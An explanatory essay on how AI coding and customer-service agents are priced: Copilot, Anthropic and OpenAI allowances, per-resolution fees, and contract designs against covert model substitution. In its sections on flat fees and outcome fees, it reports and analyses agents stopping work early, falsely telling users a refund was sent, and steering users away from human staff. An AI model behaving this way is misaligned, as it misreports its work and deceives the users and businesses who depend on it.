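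New customers probably explain little of the growth in early June, because GitHub was still not accepting new individual subscribers when the new billing began (GitHub, 2026). But GitHub had promised to loosen its usage limits after the switch, and it gave business customers extra credits from June to August, raising the monthly amount from $19 to $30 per user on one plan and from $39 to $70 on the other. Those changes might have increased use under any pricing scheme. Still, the figures suggest that charging by the token didn't drive away enough customers to shrink the business.

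GitHub now earns money from work that it used to give away. Subagents and background tasks, such as condensing a long conversation, use up credits (GitHub, *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK*, 2026). In August, GitHub (2026) announced that automated code reviews would move from the "Lite" effort level to "Balanced" unless customers chose otherwise by September 28. A more thorough review may well catch more faults, but the customer now pays for the extra tokens, which GitHub would have paid for itself when it charged a fixed number of requests per review.

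## Selling a subscription with an allowance

Copilot's plans gave subscribers a monthly allowance of prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI instead sell subscriptions in which jobs that need more processing use up more of the allowance, which refills every five hours, every week or both. After paying the fee, customers pay nothing more for another hour of agent work until the allowance runs out. The seller pays for that hour, so it keeps more of the fee when customers leave their allowance unused. Unused allowance expires, as Copilot's did, so customers also have a reason to use what is left on jobs that are barely worth doing.

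### How light users pay for heavy ones

Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Eighty of them use $5 of computing, 18 use $30 and two use $200. The seller collects $2,000, spends $1,340 and keeps $660. Twenty customers cost more than they pay, and the other 80 cover the difference.

Then five of the light users start running agents day and night, using $400 of computing each.

| | Seller's costs | Seller's profit |
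|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | $1,340 | $660 |
| Five customers run agents around the clock | $3,315 | −$1,315 |
| The same, with use capped at $60 per customer | $1,335 | $665 |

The seller could cover its costs by charging everyone $33.15, but only if nobody left. If the higher price drove away the 75 remaining light users, the other 25 would have to pay $117.60 each. A cap of $60 restores the original profit and restricts only seven customers.

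Before agents, people's working hours kept most use low. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, and one person can run several at once. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* similarly argues that business subscriptions were profitable only while most people used a small part of what they had paid for.

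Reports of extreme use can exaggerate the seller's loss, because they usually value tokens at list price. A customer on a $200 plan who uses $400 of tokens at list price may still be profitable if those tokens cost the seller less than $200 to process.

### How Anthropic changed its plans

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans, on top of the existing limits that reset every five hours. The announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that the new limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. Some customers were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models on a $200 plan. At $200 a month, it takes the fees of 100 customers on that plan to equal $20,000 of use.

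VentureBeat reported that most customers on the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model, or 24 to 40 hours with the more expensive Opus 4. Since a week has 168 hours, one typical Sonnet agent could have run continuously without reaching the limit. The limits mainly restricted people who ran several agents at once or relied on Opus. Customers who reached them could buy more usage at Anthropic's standard token prices.

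On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowance with outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Subscribers could still use it with Claude but had to pay separately. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic said these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". It offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid use.

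Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic hadn't built its subscriptions for the way people used these tools, and that it was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API, through which programmers buy model access by the token. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open source, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). He had joined OpenAI in February, so he wasn't a neutral critic. But whatever its purpose, the rule gave Anthropic's own harness a price advantage, because subscriptions still covered Claude Code.

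Cherny also gave the technical reason that outside tools often made poor use of caching (VentureBeat, 2026). In the earlier example with Fable 5.2, a 100-turn run cost $6.52 with caching and $97.20 without it. But poor caching doesn't by itself make a separate bill necessary. If the allowance reflected the full cost of processing, a wasteful harness would use it up sooner. Even then, the seller would lose money if many more customers used their whole allowance every week, which is easy to do with an agent that works unattended.

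In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would receive a separate monthly credit for automated work from June 15. According to gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site, the credit would cover outside apps, programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, and Claude Code runs that nobody was directing. It matched the monthly fee, at $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Anthropic would deduct tokens at list price, and unused credit would expire each month. Work that a person directed in Claude Code would still use the ordinary allowance.

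Many developers saw this as a cut. Theo Browne, who makes videos about programming, told people who used their subscriptions with certain outside coding tools that the change cut their usage by a factor of 25. The actual loss would have depended on how much each person had used before. At Fable 5.2's current prices, a $20 credit would pay for three of the 100-turn runs.

The plan separated attended from unattended work, which isn't quite the same as separating light from heavy use. Someone who ran one small automated check a day would have needed the credit, but someone directing several agents from a terminal would not.

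Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to begin. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that automated runs and third-party apps still used the subscription allowance, but gave no reason for the pause. On October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Customers can spend the credits on automated work run through the API, but automated work run through an ordinary subscription login still counts against the allowance. The October credits added to what customers already had, whereas the May plan would have replaced part of it.

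### OpenAI's plans in 2026

OpenAI introduced a $100 plan in April, the same price as Anthropic's cheaper Max plan. It included five times as much Codex use as the $20 Plus plan, or ten times during a temporary promotion. According to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, the $200 plan included 20 times as much as Plus, so it offered twice as much use per dollar as either cheaper plan without the promotion. A discount like this attracts people who expect to use most of their allowance, who are the most likely to cost the company more than they pay.

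OpenAI also tried to spread use over time. In April it changed the Plus plan to make customers less likely to use up a week's allowance in one day, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI halves its Pro price to $100 for heavy Codex users*. That summer it removed the five-hour limit for Plus customers as an experiment, then restored it on August 25. Thibault Sottiaux, the technical lead for Codex, said that Plus customers were often casual or new users, and that many would use up their weekly allowance too quickly without the shorter limit, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). A five-hour limit can therefore help customers who would otherwise run out early in the week, but it is less helpful to someone whose overnight job stops when it reaches the limit.

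On September 29, OpenAI added a $500 plan and reopened the $200 plan to new customers, with a smaller allowance. Existing customers were to keep the old allowance for another month. According to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, the head of Codex said the new version of the $200 plan would be worth half as much as the old one at API prices. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promised not to bring back the five-hour limit on that plan.

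OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributed the smaller allowance to "our increasingly efficient models". If a new model needs half as many tokens for each job, customers can do as much work as before with half the allowance. If it needs only a quarter fewer tokens, they can do two thirds as much with that allowance. OpenAI cancelled the cut a month later.

OpenAI took a different approach to outside software. In the same set of changes, it let some Plus and Pro customers use their allowance in participating apps and set a limit for each app (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). It also launched dots, agents that keep working between conversations, and didn't count their use against the allowance for the first month. This gave customers an incentive to use dots heavily that month, but they couldn't know what the same use would cost afterwards because OpenAI hadn't yet published the terms.

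### Do flat fees lead to weaker work?

A seller that has already collected its fee saves money if its agents stop early, reason less or run on a cheaper model, but loses money if customers notice and cancel. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) works out which effect is larger when customers either retry a failed task or give up.

Suppose an attempt costs the seller 10 cents and succeeds half the time. A customer who retries until the task succeeds costs the seller an average of 20 cents per task. If 1% of customers who give up on a task also cancel, and each would have brought in $10 of future profit, an abandoned task costs the seller an average of 10 cents in lost profit. A customer who gives up after one failure therefore costs an average of 15 cents per task: 10 cents for the attempt, plus a 50% chance of losing another 10 cents. The seller would save an average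 of 5 cents per task by making the service slow enough that customers stop retrying.

If 3% of them cancelled, an abandoned task would cost the seller 30 cents. A customer who gave up after one failure would cost 25 cents, so patient customers would be cheaper to serve. In general, Mahmood shows that slowing the service saves money when an abandoned task costs the seller less than the computing for an average success. He suggests that customers cancel more readily, that sellers offer guarantees, or that customers choose the model themselves. He assumes that customers know how the seller assigns tasks to models, but concedes that they usually don't.

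A weaker model can also increase the load on a seller's computers. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) gives an example in which a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per task and always succeeds. A smaller model takes 60 milliseconds per attempt but fails 60% of the time, and users retry after 80% of those failures. Each task then takes an average of 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds of computing time. The smaller model uses 42% less electricity but 15% more computing capacity, so a seller that switched to it during a rush would make the queue longer. Almost a quarter of tasks would still fail.

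Sanabria chose these numbers for illustration and assumes that users retry immediately. That assumption is unrealistic for most people but fairly close to how an agent behaves when it reruns a failing test. If agents keep retrying, they may therefore give sellers less reason to weaken the service than chat users do.

Complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 offer some evidence of what happens in practice. Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. The average number of times the agent read code before editing it had fallen from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, citing The Register. A script that detected the agent stopping early, avoiding responsibility for problems or asking for permission found no cases before March 8 and about ten a day for the rest of the month.

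Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing the reasoning itself. In April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it traced the complaints to three other changes and denied ever intentionally degrading its models.

| Change in 2026 | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
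| Default effort lowered from high to medium, March 4 to April 7 | Long delays that made the program appear frozen | Slightly weaker results in Anthropic's tests, and complaints from users |
| Old reasoning removed from idle sessions, March 26 to April 10 | Faster and cheaper restarts after an hour's pause | A bug removed reasoning at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
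| Instruction to write less, April 16 to April 20 | Opus 4.7 was wordy | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Lower effort saves the seller computing, but it also makes a customer's allowance last longer, which Anthropic gave as another benefit. We therefore can't tell from the change alone whose interest it served. Most users stayed on medium effort, the default, even after Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, which shows how much the default matters.

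The bug is poor evidence of cost-cutting because it made text drop out of the cache, which raised the cost of processing that text. Anthropic believes this is also why customers reported their allowances running out faster. It reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23.

Laurenzo's figures fit the prediction that agents on a flat fee will stop early and work less carefully, and the early stopping began within days of the change in effort. But the figures come from one demanding group of projects and measure the agent's habits, not how many jobs it finished. The changes also affected Claude Code itself, so they presumably reached people who used it and paid by the token. Anthropic reported no problem with its API, but API customers with their own harness would not have received Claude Code's defaults or instructions.

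A fair test would run the same jobs with the same harness version and effort setting, half through a subscription and half at token prices. If the subscription runs were consistently shorter or less successful, the flat fee would be a plausible cause. The Claude Code episode supports the more modest conclusion that a seller can change how much work an agent does without changing the price, and that finding out what happened may take weeks.

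### Switching models without telling the customer

A seller can also keep the price and allowance the same and send some requests to a cheaper model. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) treats usage caps, context limits and the choice of model for each request as ways to vary quality, so access to a newer model doesn't prove that a plan has improved.

OpenAI has announced several changes of this kind. In September 2026 it stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro customers from its quick "Instant" mode to a slower reasoning mode, so anyone who wants more reasoning must select it. In October it told customers that a default setting might now use the model GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Customers who don't read release notes might notice only that the answers had changed.

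When customers use up their allowance for a particular model, OpenAI may make that model unavailable until the allowance resets. This interrupts a long run, but the customer knows why. If the seller instead switched to a weaker model at turn 60 without telling the customer, that model would continue from the stronger one's plan and half-finished files, and the customer might blame the harness or the task for any drop in quality.

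Customers who run long jobs should choose the model themselves where the plan allows it, although nothing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's plan changes shows that either company secretly substitutes models.

### Shared and resold accounts

Customers can also hide information from the seller, such as how many people use an account. In the example with 100 subscribers, four light users could share one account. They would still use $20 of computing between them, but the seller would collect $20 instead of $80. A reseller can do this on a larger scale by filling the hours when each buyer is asleep with other buyers' work.

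When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, it told VentureBeat that account sharing and reselling were affecting performance for everyone. OpenAI also forbids both practices. A limit on each account caps its total usage, even when the seller can't tell how many people share it. But honest customers who work long hours reach the same limit, and resellers can buy more accounts.

### Limits that customers cannot see

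Few subscribers know exactly how much use they have bought. In November 2026, Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* described the allowance as five times the Pro plan's, with a separate weekly limit for the model Fable. Anthropic also reserved the right to limit use in other ways at its discretion. OpenAI's Codex guide from May gave Plus customers 15 to 80 messages every five hours with GPT-5.5, depending on the size and complexity of the work.

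The wide range is understandable because the cost of a message varies so much, but it makes plans hard to compare. The seller can also change how quickly a job uses up the allowance without changing the advertised limits. In November, OpenAI told Codex customers that it had been deducting too little from their allowances for some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Customers now reach their limits sooner at the same price. Gupta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI's email gave no figures. The correction may be fair, but customers had no way to check its size.

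An uncertain limit also makes long jobs hard to plan. *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an evaluation run on ordinary consumer subscriptions. The researchers exhausted their Anthropic allowance partway through and had to spread one evaluation over a couple of days. The same tests on OpenAI's and Google's models finished without interruption. For a coding agent, such a pause can also let the cache expire, so the agent uses part of the next allowance to reread the old text.

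Customers can estimate their allowance if the seller shows what percentage they have used. Suppose a trial job that would cost $6.52 at token prices uses 4% of the weekly allowance. The whole allowance is then worth about $163 at those prices. If the same job uses 5% a month later, either the allowance has shrunk to about $130 or the seller has changed how it counts usage. The customer should repeat the job a few times before drawing either conclusion.

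### Paying for use beyond the allowance

Anthropic and OpenAI both let subscribers buy more use when the allowance runs out. This combines a flat fee with a price per token.

| | Within the allowance | Beyond the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's cost for another step | No money, but less allowance remains | The price of its tokens |
| Customer's incentive | To run anything of some value | To stop when a step isn't worth its price |
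| Seller's gain from another step | A loss equal to its cost | The price minus the cost |
| Seller's incentive | Shorter runs and cheaper models | Longer runs |

In the earlier $20 job, a million tokens cost the seller $1 and the customer $1.50, and the efficient run used 4.16 million tokens. If the customer has 3 million tokens of allowance left, they will use those and buy another 350,000 for about 52 cents. If they have 6 million about to expire, they will use them all. The 1.84 million tokens beyond the efficient amount add $1.20 of value and cost the seller $1.84.

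The incentives also depend on whether customers expect to reach the limit. Someone who runs out every week has to buy a token later for each one they use now, so they have reason to economise from the first day. The seller earns its margin on the extra tokens they buy, so it gains from longer runs even while they are still using their allowance. For someone who never comes near the limit, extra use is free and the seller gains from shorter runs. A change to an agent's default effort could therefore raise profits from one customer and lower them from another.

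The seller also decides where the allowance ends and how quickly each kind of work uses it. OpenAI's fastest service, Ultrafast, uses the allowance at eight times the standard rate but purchased credits at only six times. Customers might prefer to save the allowance for ordinary work and use credits for Ultrafast, but OpenAI always takes from the allowance first.

Businesses are moving toward paying for nearly all of their use. Forrester reports that Anthropic replaced business seats costing $40 or $200 a month with seats at $10 for general users and $20 for Claude Code users, and now charges for tokens separately. A business would pay less for an engineer who had a $200 seat if the engineer used less than $180 of tokens a month, which is enough for about 27 of the 100-turn runs with Fable 5.2. Light users stop paying for heavy ones, but the business takes on the risk of an expensive month.

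A large contract can bring back the incentives of an allowance. If a company must pay for $100,000 of tokens a year whether or not it uses them, and has used only $60,000 by December, its staff can spend the remaining $40,000 running agents on almost anything at no extra cost. Forrester advises customers to ask how the seller estimated their use before they commit to an amount, and to negotiate a range within which use can vary without affecting their discount.

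## Charging for a finished task

A seller paid by the finished task bears the cost of every step, as it does under a flat fee, but earns nothing unless it can bill for a result. The definition of a billable result varies widely. Salesforce, which sells sales and customer service software, has charged for its Agentforce agents by the conversation, by the completed action and by the resolved problem. Here, "customer" means the business that buys the agent, and "users" means the people who contact that business for help.

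A conversation costs $2 whether or not the agent solves the problem. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists an action, such as updating a record, at 20 credits and a resolution at 400. At $500 per 100,000 credits, that is 10 cents per action and $2 per resolution. If an agent handles 100 conversations and takes six actions in each, the customer pays $200 when charged by conversation, $60 when charged by action, and $2 for each resolution when charged by resolution.

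| Fee | Bill if the agent resolves 70 | Bill if it resolves 20 | Who bears the cost of a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per conversation | $200 | $200 | Customer |
| 10 cents per action | $60 | $60 | Customer, for every action completed |
| $2 per resolution | $140 | $40 | Seller |

Only the fee per resolution lowers the customer's bill when the agent gets worse, but it includes a large premium. If the agent resolves 70 problems, the fee per action works out at 86 cents per resolution, compared with $2 under the fee per resolution. The $2 fee is cheaper only if the agent resolves fewer than 30. The true premium is smaller than this difference, because customers who pay by the action also pay for data queries that the $2 fee includes.

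One invoice can mix these units. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, charges for both resolved requests and steps in automated workflows. Checking for a condition counts as a step even when the condition isn't met, according to Breeze's *Atlassian pricing changes in 2026*.

Payment by results is also reaching other kinds of work. 董 writes in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, that OpenAI has offered to let some large customers pay only after its AI completes a task. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, promises credits of up to $10 million if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than the customer paid. That promise requires someone to value the engineering work, which is much harder than counting conversations.

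### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom charges 99 cents for each problem that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to these charges, counts both confirmed resolutions, where the user replies with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed ones, where the user leaves after an answer without asking for more help. When Fin works inside another company's help-desk software, Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours without a reply, according to Fin's pricing page.

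A conversation also counts as resolved if the user leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the user later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. Starting a new conversation about the same problem apparently doesn't cancel the first charge and could add a second.

Intercom doesn't charge if the user goes silent after Fin asks a clarifying question. Suppose 200 users with unclear requests will leave after Fin's next message, whatever it contains. Intercom earns $198 from them ($0.99 each) if Fin guesses at an answer, but nothing if Fin asks what they meant.

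Salesforce introduced its fee per resolution in July 2026 with Agentforce Help Agent. At launch, it promised not to charge if a user "walks away unhappy". *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports the precise rules, as given by Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive. For Salesforce to charge, the user and agent must exchange at least two rounds of messages, and the user's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The user must also either finish without asking for a person or give explicitly positive feedback at the end.

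Under these rules, a conversation counts as resolved after two hours of silence in text or ten minutes in a voice call. Raje acknowledged that Salesforce can't tell why someone closed the page. The customer therefore pays $2 even when an unhappy user leaves without comment, although the launch announcement implied otherwise.

Atlassian scheduled its first charges for December 3, 2026, at $1.00 for each request its AI agent resolves. To count as a resolution, according to Atlassian's *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*, the agent must give a complete answer without handing the conversation to the customer's staff, and a language model must judge that the request was resolved. Atlassian doesn't explain how the model treats conversations where the person never replies. Atlassian runs the model and collects the fee, so it would earn more if the model were slightly lenient. Customers can check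 for this by reading a sample of the conversations the model counted as resolved.

| What happens | Fin | Agentforce Help Agent | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says the answer helped | Charge | Charge | Charge if the judge agrees |
| User goes silent after an answer | Charge | Charge after two hours, or ten minutes by voice | Judge decides |
| User goes silent after a question | No charge | Apparently a charge, after the same waiting times | No charge without a complete answer |
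| User asks for a person | Usually no charge | Charge only if final feedback is positive | No charge after a handoff |
| Agent hands over as the customer planned | Charge | Charge only if final feedback is positive | No charge |

Intercom can charge for a resolution even when the user has asked for a person. This happens if Fin is set to collect some information first and the user gives up without supplying it.

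Summaries can make these terms sound stricter than they are, so customers should rely on the contract. For example, Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says the 99-cent charge applies only when the user confirms that the answer worked.

### A larger bill for the same work

A seller can increase its revenue by changing the definition of a billable result. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a month at $1 per result. It solves the user's problem in 550 of them. Of those 550 users, 400 confirm the solution and 150 leave without confirming it. In 120 other conversations, the user leaves without a solution. The remaining 330 go to a person, 80 of them through handoffs that the customer planned.

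| Definition of a billable result | Billable results | Bill | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirms the solution | 400 | $400 | $0.73 |
| User confirms or goes silent | 670 | $670 | $1.22 |
| The same, plus planned handoffs | 750 | $750 | $1.36 |

The agent does the same work in every row, but the bill in the last row is almost twice the bill in the first. The strictest definition isn't fair to the seller either, because the seller isn't paid for 150 of the problems solved. If the customer checks a sample of silent conversations and finds that 56% ended in a solution, the two sides could agree on 56 cents for each silent conversation. The bill would then be about $550, or $1 for each problem solved.

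If reading a conversation and contacting the user costs $3, checking 100 silent conversations costs $300, which is more than the roughly $120 it would save here. A business with ten times as many conversations could save about $1,200 from the same sample, although the estimate would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

Intercom made the change in the last row in March 2026, when it began charging for "outcomes" instead of resolutions alone. *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that customers often want a person to confirm sensitive steps, such as settling a disputed payment, and that Fin saves staff time by gathering information and preparing the case. This is a reasonable argument for charging something, but a planned handoff costs the same 99 cents as a full resolution, even though the customer also pays a member of staff to finish the job.

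The charge also depends on where the customer writes the instruction to hand off a conversation. Intercom bills for the handoff if the instruction is in a Procedure, a set of steps Fin follows for a particular task, but not if it is in the general rules for passing conversations to staff. A customer could avoid the charge by moving some instructions into the general rules, so both sides can exploit the definition.

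Intercom also charges when an employee takes over or closes a conversation, as long as Fin has already answered and the user hasn't asked for more help. Without this rule, a business could let Fin answer the question and then have an employee step in to avoid paying.

### Stopping early, false reports and unwanted cases

A fee for a result gives the seller no reason to improve the work after it qualifies for payment. In the 100-turn coding run with Fable 5.2, ten extra turns near the end to tidy the code would cost about 80 cents, which the seller saves by stopping once the code passes the agreed tests. If a customer pays $10 for each change that passes, but its reviewers reject a quarter of those changes, each usable one costs $13.33 plus the reviewers' time.

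False reports of success can be even cheaper for the seller. An agent might tell a user that a refund is on its way when it never sent the request to the payment system. The user replies "thanks", which counts as a confirmed resolution with Fin. The seller may not have intended this, but it collects the fee unless the user comes back. For work that changes a record, the customer should tie payment to the record, such as a completed refund, instead of to the conversation.

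The seller also gains from choosing easy cases. Suppose a password reset costs 5 cents and almost always succeeds, while an attempt to settle a billing dispute costs 60 cents and succeeds 40% of the time. Each settled dispute costs the seller $1.50 on average. If it charges 99 cents per resolution, it loses money on disputes, so it does better to handle the password resets and pass disputes straight to the customer's staff.

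Declining to attempt a dispute could leave the seller and customer worse off overall. If the customer would pay a person $6 to handle each dispute, an attempt that costs 60 cents saves an average of $2.40 in staff time. Charging a different fee for each type of case would help, though customers and sellers would then argue about how to classify each case.

The incentive can reverse once the agent has started a conversation, because a handoff usually earns the seller nothing, while a user who gives up trying to reach a person may count as a silent resolution. At $2 per resolution, a seller could earn more by making staff hard to reach than by improving the answers. These three companies' terms don't show that they do this, but customers should test how quickly users can reach a person when they ask for one.

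| Failure | What the customer may notice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops once the test passes | Reviewers reject or rewrite the work | Share of billed work accepted without changes |
| Agent reports success falsely | Users return with the same problem | Agent's statements against payment and order records |
| Seller chooses easy cases | High success rate, but staff workload barely falls | Success rate for each type of case |
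| Agent hands over hard cases | Staff receive harder or half-finished cases | What the agent tried before each handoff |
| Agent makes staff hard to reach | More silent endings after requests for a person | Transcripts containing such requests |

Published success rates leave most of these questions open. Intercom reported that Fin resolved an average of 67% of conversations in March 2026, and Salesforce reported that Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million enquiries on its own help site. Neither company included the share of users who returned with the same problem. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* also points out that Salesforce measured its own product on its own data, and that by default a fee per resolution doesn't depend on whether the answer was accurate.

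Users can exploit the fee too. Martin notes in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* that someone could keep talking to the agent and repeatedly claim to be dissatisfied, which would use the seller's tokens without producing a payment. Sellers will probably want to cap the length of conversations for this reason, but a tight cap would also cut off some users with difficult problems.

### Paying enough to discourage a cheaper model

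Contract theory offers several ways to set payments for finished tasks, using whatever evidence of quality the customer can collect. Suppose a seller promises a model that succeeds 80% of the time and costs $1 per attempt, but could secretly use one that succeeds 50% of the time and costs 20 cents. The better model succeeds 30 percentage points more often but costs 80 cents more per attempt, so the seller will use it only if the fee is at least $2.67 per success.

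The customer then pays an average of $2.13 per attempt for work that costs the seller $1. The customer pays the extra $1.13 because they don't know which model did the work.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* treats this choice of payment like a statistical test. The customer should pay most for results that the promised model produces often and a cheaper one rarely. In the example, the customer could group attempts into pairs and pay $4.10 only when both succeed. Both succeed 64% of the time with the better model and 25% with the weaker one, so the payment still makes the better model worthwhile. But the average payment falls to $1.31 per attempt, because two successes are stronger evidence than one.

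The customer also needs to know the seller's costs. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen therefore propose "cost-robust" contracts, which work for a range of possible costs. If the cheaper model might cost as little as 10 cents per attempt, the fee for a single success has to rise from $2.67 to $3.00. The researchers tested their contracts on data from standard evaluations of language models and concluded that the approach could be practical, but they acknowledge that real requests are much more varied. Their results also depend on assumptions about costs.

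### Inspecting only some of the work

Better evidence about the quality of work can cost more than it saves. *Adaptive Contracts* gives an example in which the work is worth $2 to the customer and costs a careful seller $1. If a cheap check reveals nothing and a proper inspection costs another $1, the customer pays $2 in total and gains nothing.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* proposes running a cheap check first and inspecting the work only after certain results. The customer commits beforehand to when it will inspect and what it will pay for each combination of results. In a test with 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, the cheap check was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the inspection was a person comparing the answer with one from GPT-4.

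Under the best contract, the customer inspected only the short answers and paid 47 cents for each one that beat the GPT-4 answer. The customer paid 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it. Length was useful evidence of which model wrote an answer because the cheapest of the three models tended to write more than the most expensive one. Assuming a winning answer was worth $2, the customer's expected gain was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

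A second evaluation used 500 software problems from SWE-bench and success rates for six OpenAI models. The customer ran two tests and could then pay to run eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, it was best to run them if the first two both passed. When they cost more, it was best to run them only if both failed, presumably because the strongest model seldom fails both. At still higher costs, it was best not to run them. For these data, three initial tests followed by 17 more worked better than two followed by eight.

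The researchers calculated these contracts from existing results and didn't try them on actual sellers. They assumed that the customer knows how often each model passes and what it costs. In the coding test, they also assumed that each test result is independent, but real tests of the same change often fail together because of one bug. Simple inspection rules remained the best when the researchers varied the independence assumption.

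Inspecting only a random share of the code that passes the first tests, such as 10%, could be cheaper. But in theory the customer could keep inspecting less often and promising more for a good result. A 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100 give the seller the same average income, but the second cuts the customer's inspection costs by 90%. Few sellers would accept such a gamble, so the researchers suggest that an inspection should only ever reduce the payment, or that customers shouldn't promise to inspect at a fixed rate.

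### When the customer can leave at any time

Both kinds of contract can fail when the customer decides when to leave. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* considers a customer who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds and then leaves, as someone trying to prove a theorem might. On average, the better model in the example above would need 1.25 attempts, costing the seller $1.25, and the weaker model would need two, costing 40 cents. Since the seller receives one fee in either case, it earns more with the weaker model however high the fee is.

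The problem arises whenever the better model costs more per success. On a set of 50 coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much. A seller whose customer left after the first success would therefore prefer Sonnet.

Paying only for an unbroken series of successes fails for another reason. A customer who leaves after the first failure never pays, because the failure breaks the series. A seller that expects this will use the cheapest model.

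The proposed contract avoids both problems. After each job, the customer takes the probability of getting all the results so far from the weaker model and divides it by the probability of getting them from the promised one. In the example, this ratio starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 0.625 and each failure by 2.5, so two successes slightly more than offset one failure. When the relationship ends, the customer pays a fixed sum if the ratio is 1 or less.

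The fixed sum has to be large enough to cover the worst time at which the customer might leave. If the customer can stay for at most two jobs, the sum is $4.10, the same as the payment for a successful pair, but a customer who leaves after one success also pays it. A customer who often leaves early would therefore pay a lot for protection against a cheaper model.

The researchers tested their contracts on invented data and on results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. A contract designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Sonnet 3.7 also discouraged the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in the invented data, such a contract could fail to discourage a model that was both worse and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

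Customers who don't know the models' success rates could instead hold the seller to a promised average quality by keeping a running score that rises when results fall short of it and drops when they exceed it. They can set the rule for withholding payment so that bad luck leaves an honest seller unpaid in, say, at most 5% of relationships. A more lenient rule protects the seller better, but customers must then pay more to keep the weaker model unattractive to the seller.

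This protection also depends on customers being able to measure quality and having enough bargaining power to set the terms. The researchers considered a seller that had no competitors and chose between two ways of assigning models. For now, these contracts are best suited to large buyers with many similar jobs, and even those buyers would pay for whatever their quality test measures.

### The seller's reason to remove waste

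Despite these problems, charging for results makes the seller pay for wasted steps, and the seller is best placed to reduce them. A customer who pays by the token may never notice such steps, but a seller paid by results can look for the same mistake across thousands of runs, change the harness and keep the savings.

The seller also has a reason to give up on hopeless jobs and to choose the model with the lowest cost per success. If Intercom resolves 67% of conversations at 99 cents each, it takes in an average of 66 cents per conversation. It makes a profit only if its average cost per conversation, including those that fail, is lower than that. Cutting this cost from 40 to 30 cents would raise its margin from 26 to 36 cents.

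Intercom reports that Fin's resolution rate has risen every month. This is consistent with the argument that charging for finished tasks encourages a company to improve its product, but doesn't prove it, because language models have also improved and Intercom would want a better product under any pricing scheme. The count of resolutions also includes conversations in which the user stopped replying.

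### Why Salesforce keeps changing what it charges for

Salesforce has moved towards this scheme through several other ways of charging. It launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation. Martin reports that customers complained about inflexible and unclear costs and weren't sure whether they would be charged for conversations that achieved nothing. In May 2025 Salesforce introduced credits, which let customers pay for each action. A conversation with three actions then cost 30 cents instead of $2, but customers had to predict how many actions their users' problems would need.

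In August 2025 Salesforce added new ways to pay for Agentforce, including one with no upfront commitment. *Salesforce Makes Changes to Its Agentforce Pricing Model (Again!)* (Fisher, 2025) reports that only 8,000 of the company's more than 150,000 customers were using Agentforce as of that May. Salesforce therefore had good reason to remove obstacles for buyers. It later returned to charging per employee, and TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* warned that this would be poor value for employees who barely used the tools. The fee per resolution followed in July 2026.

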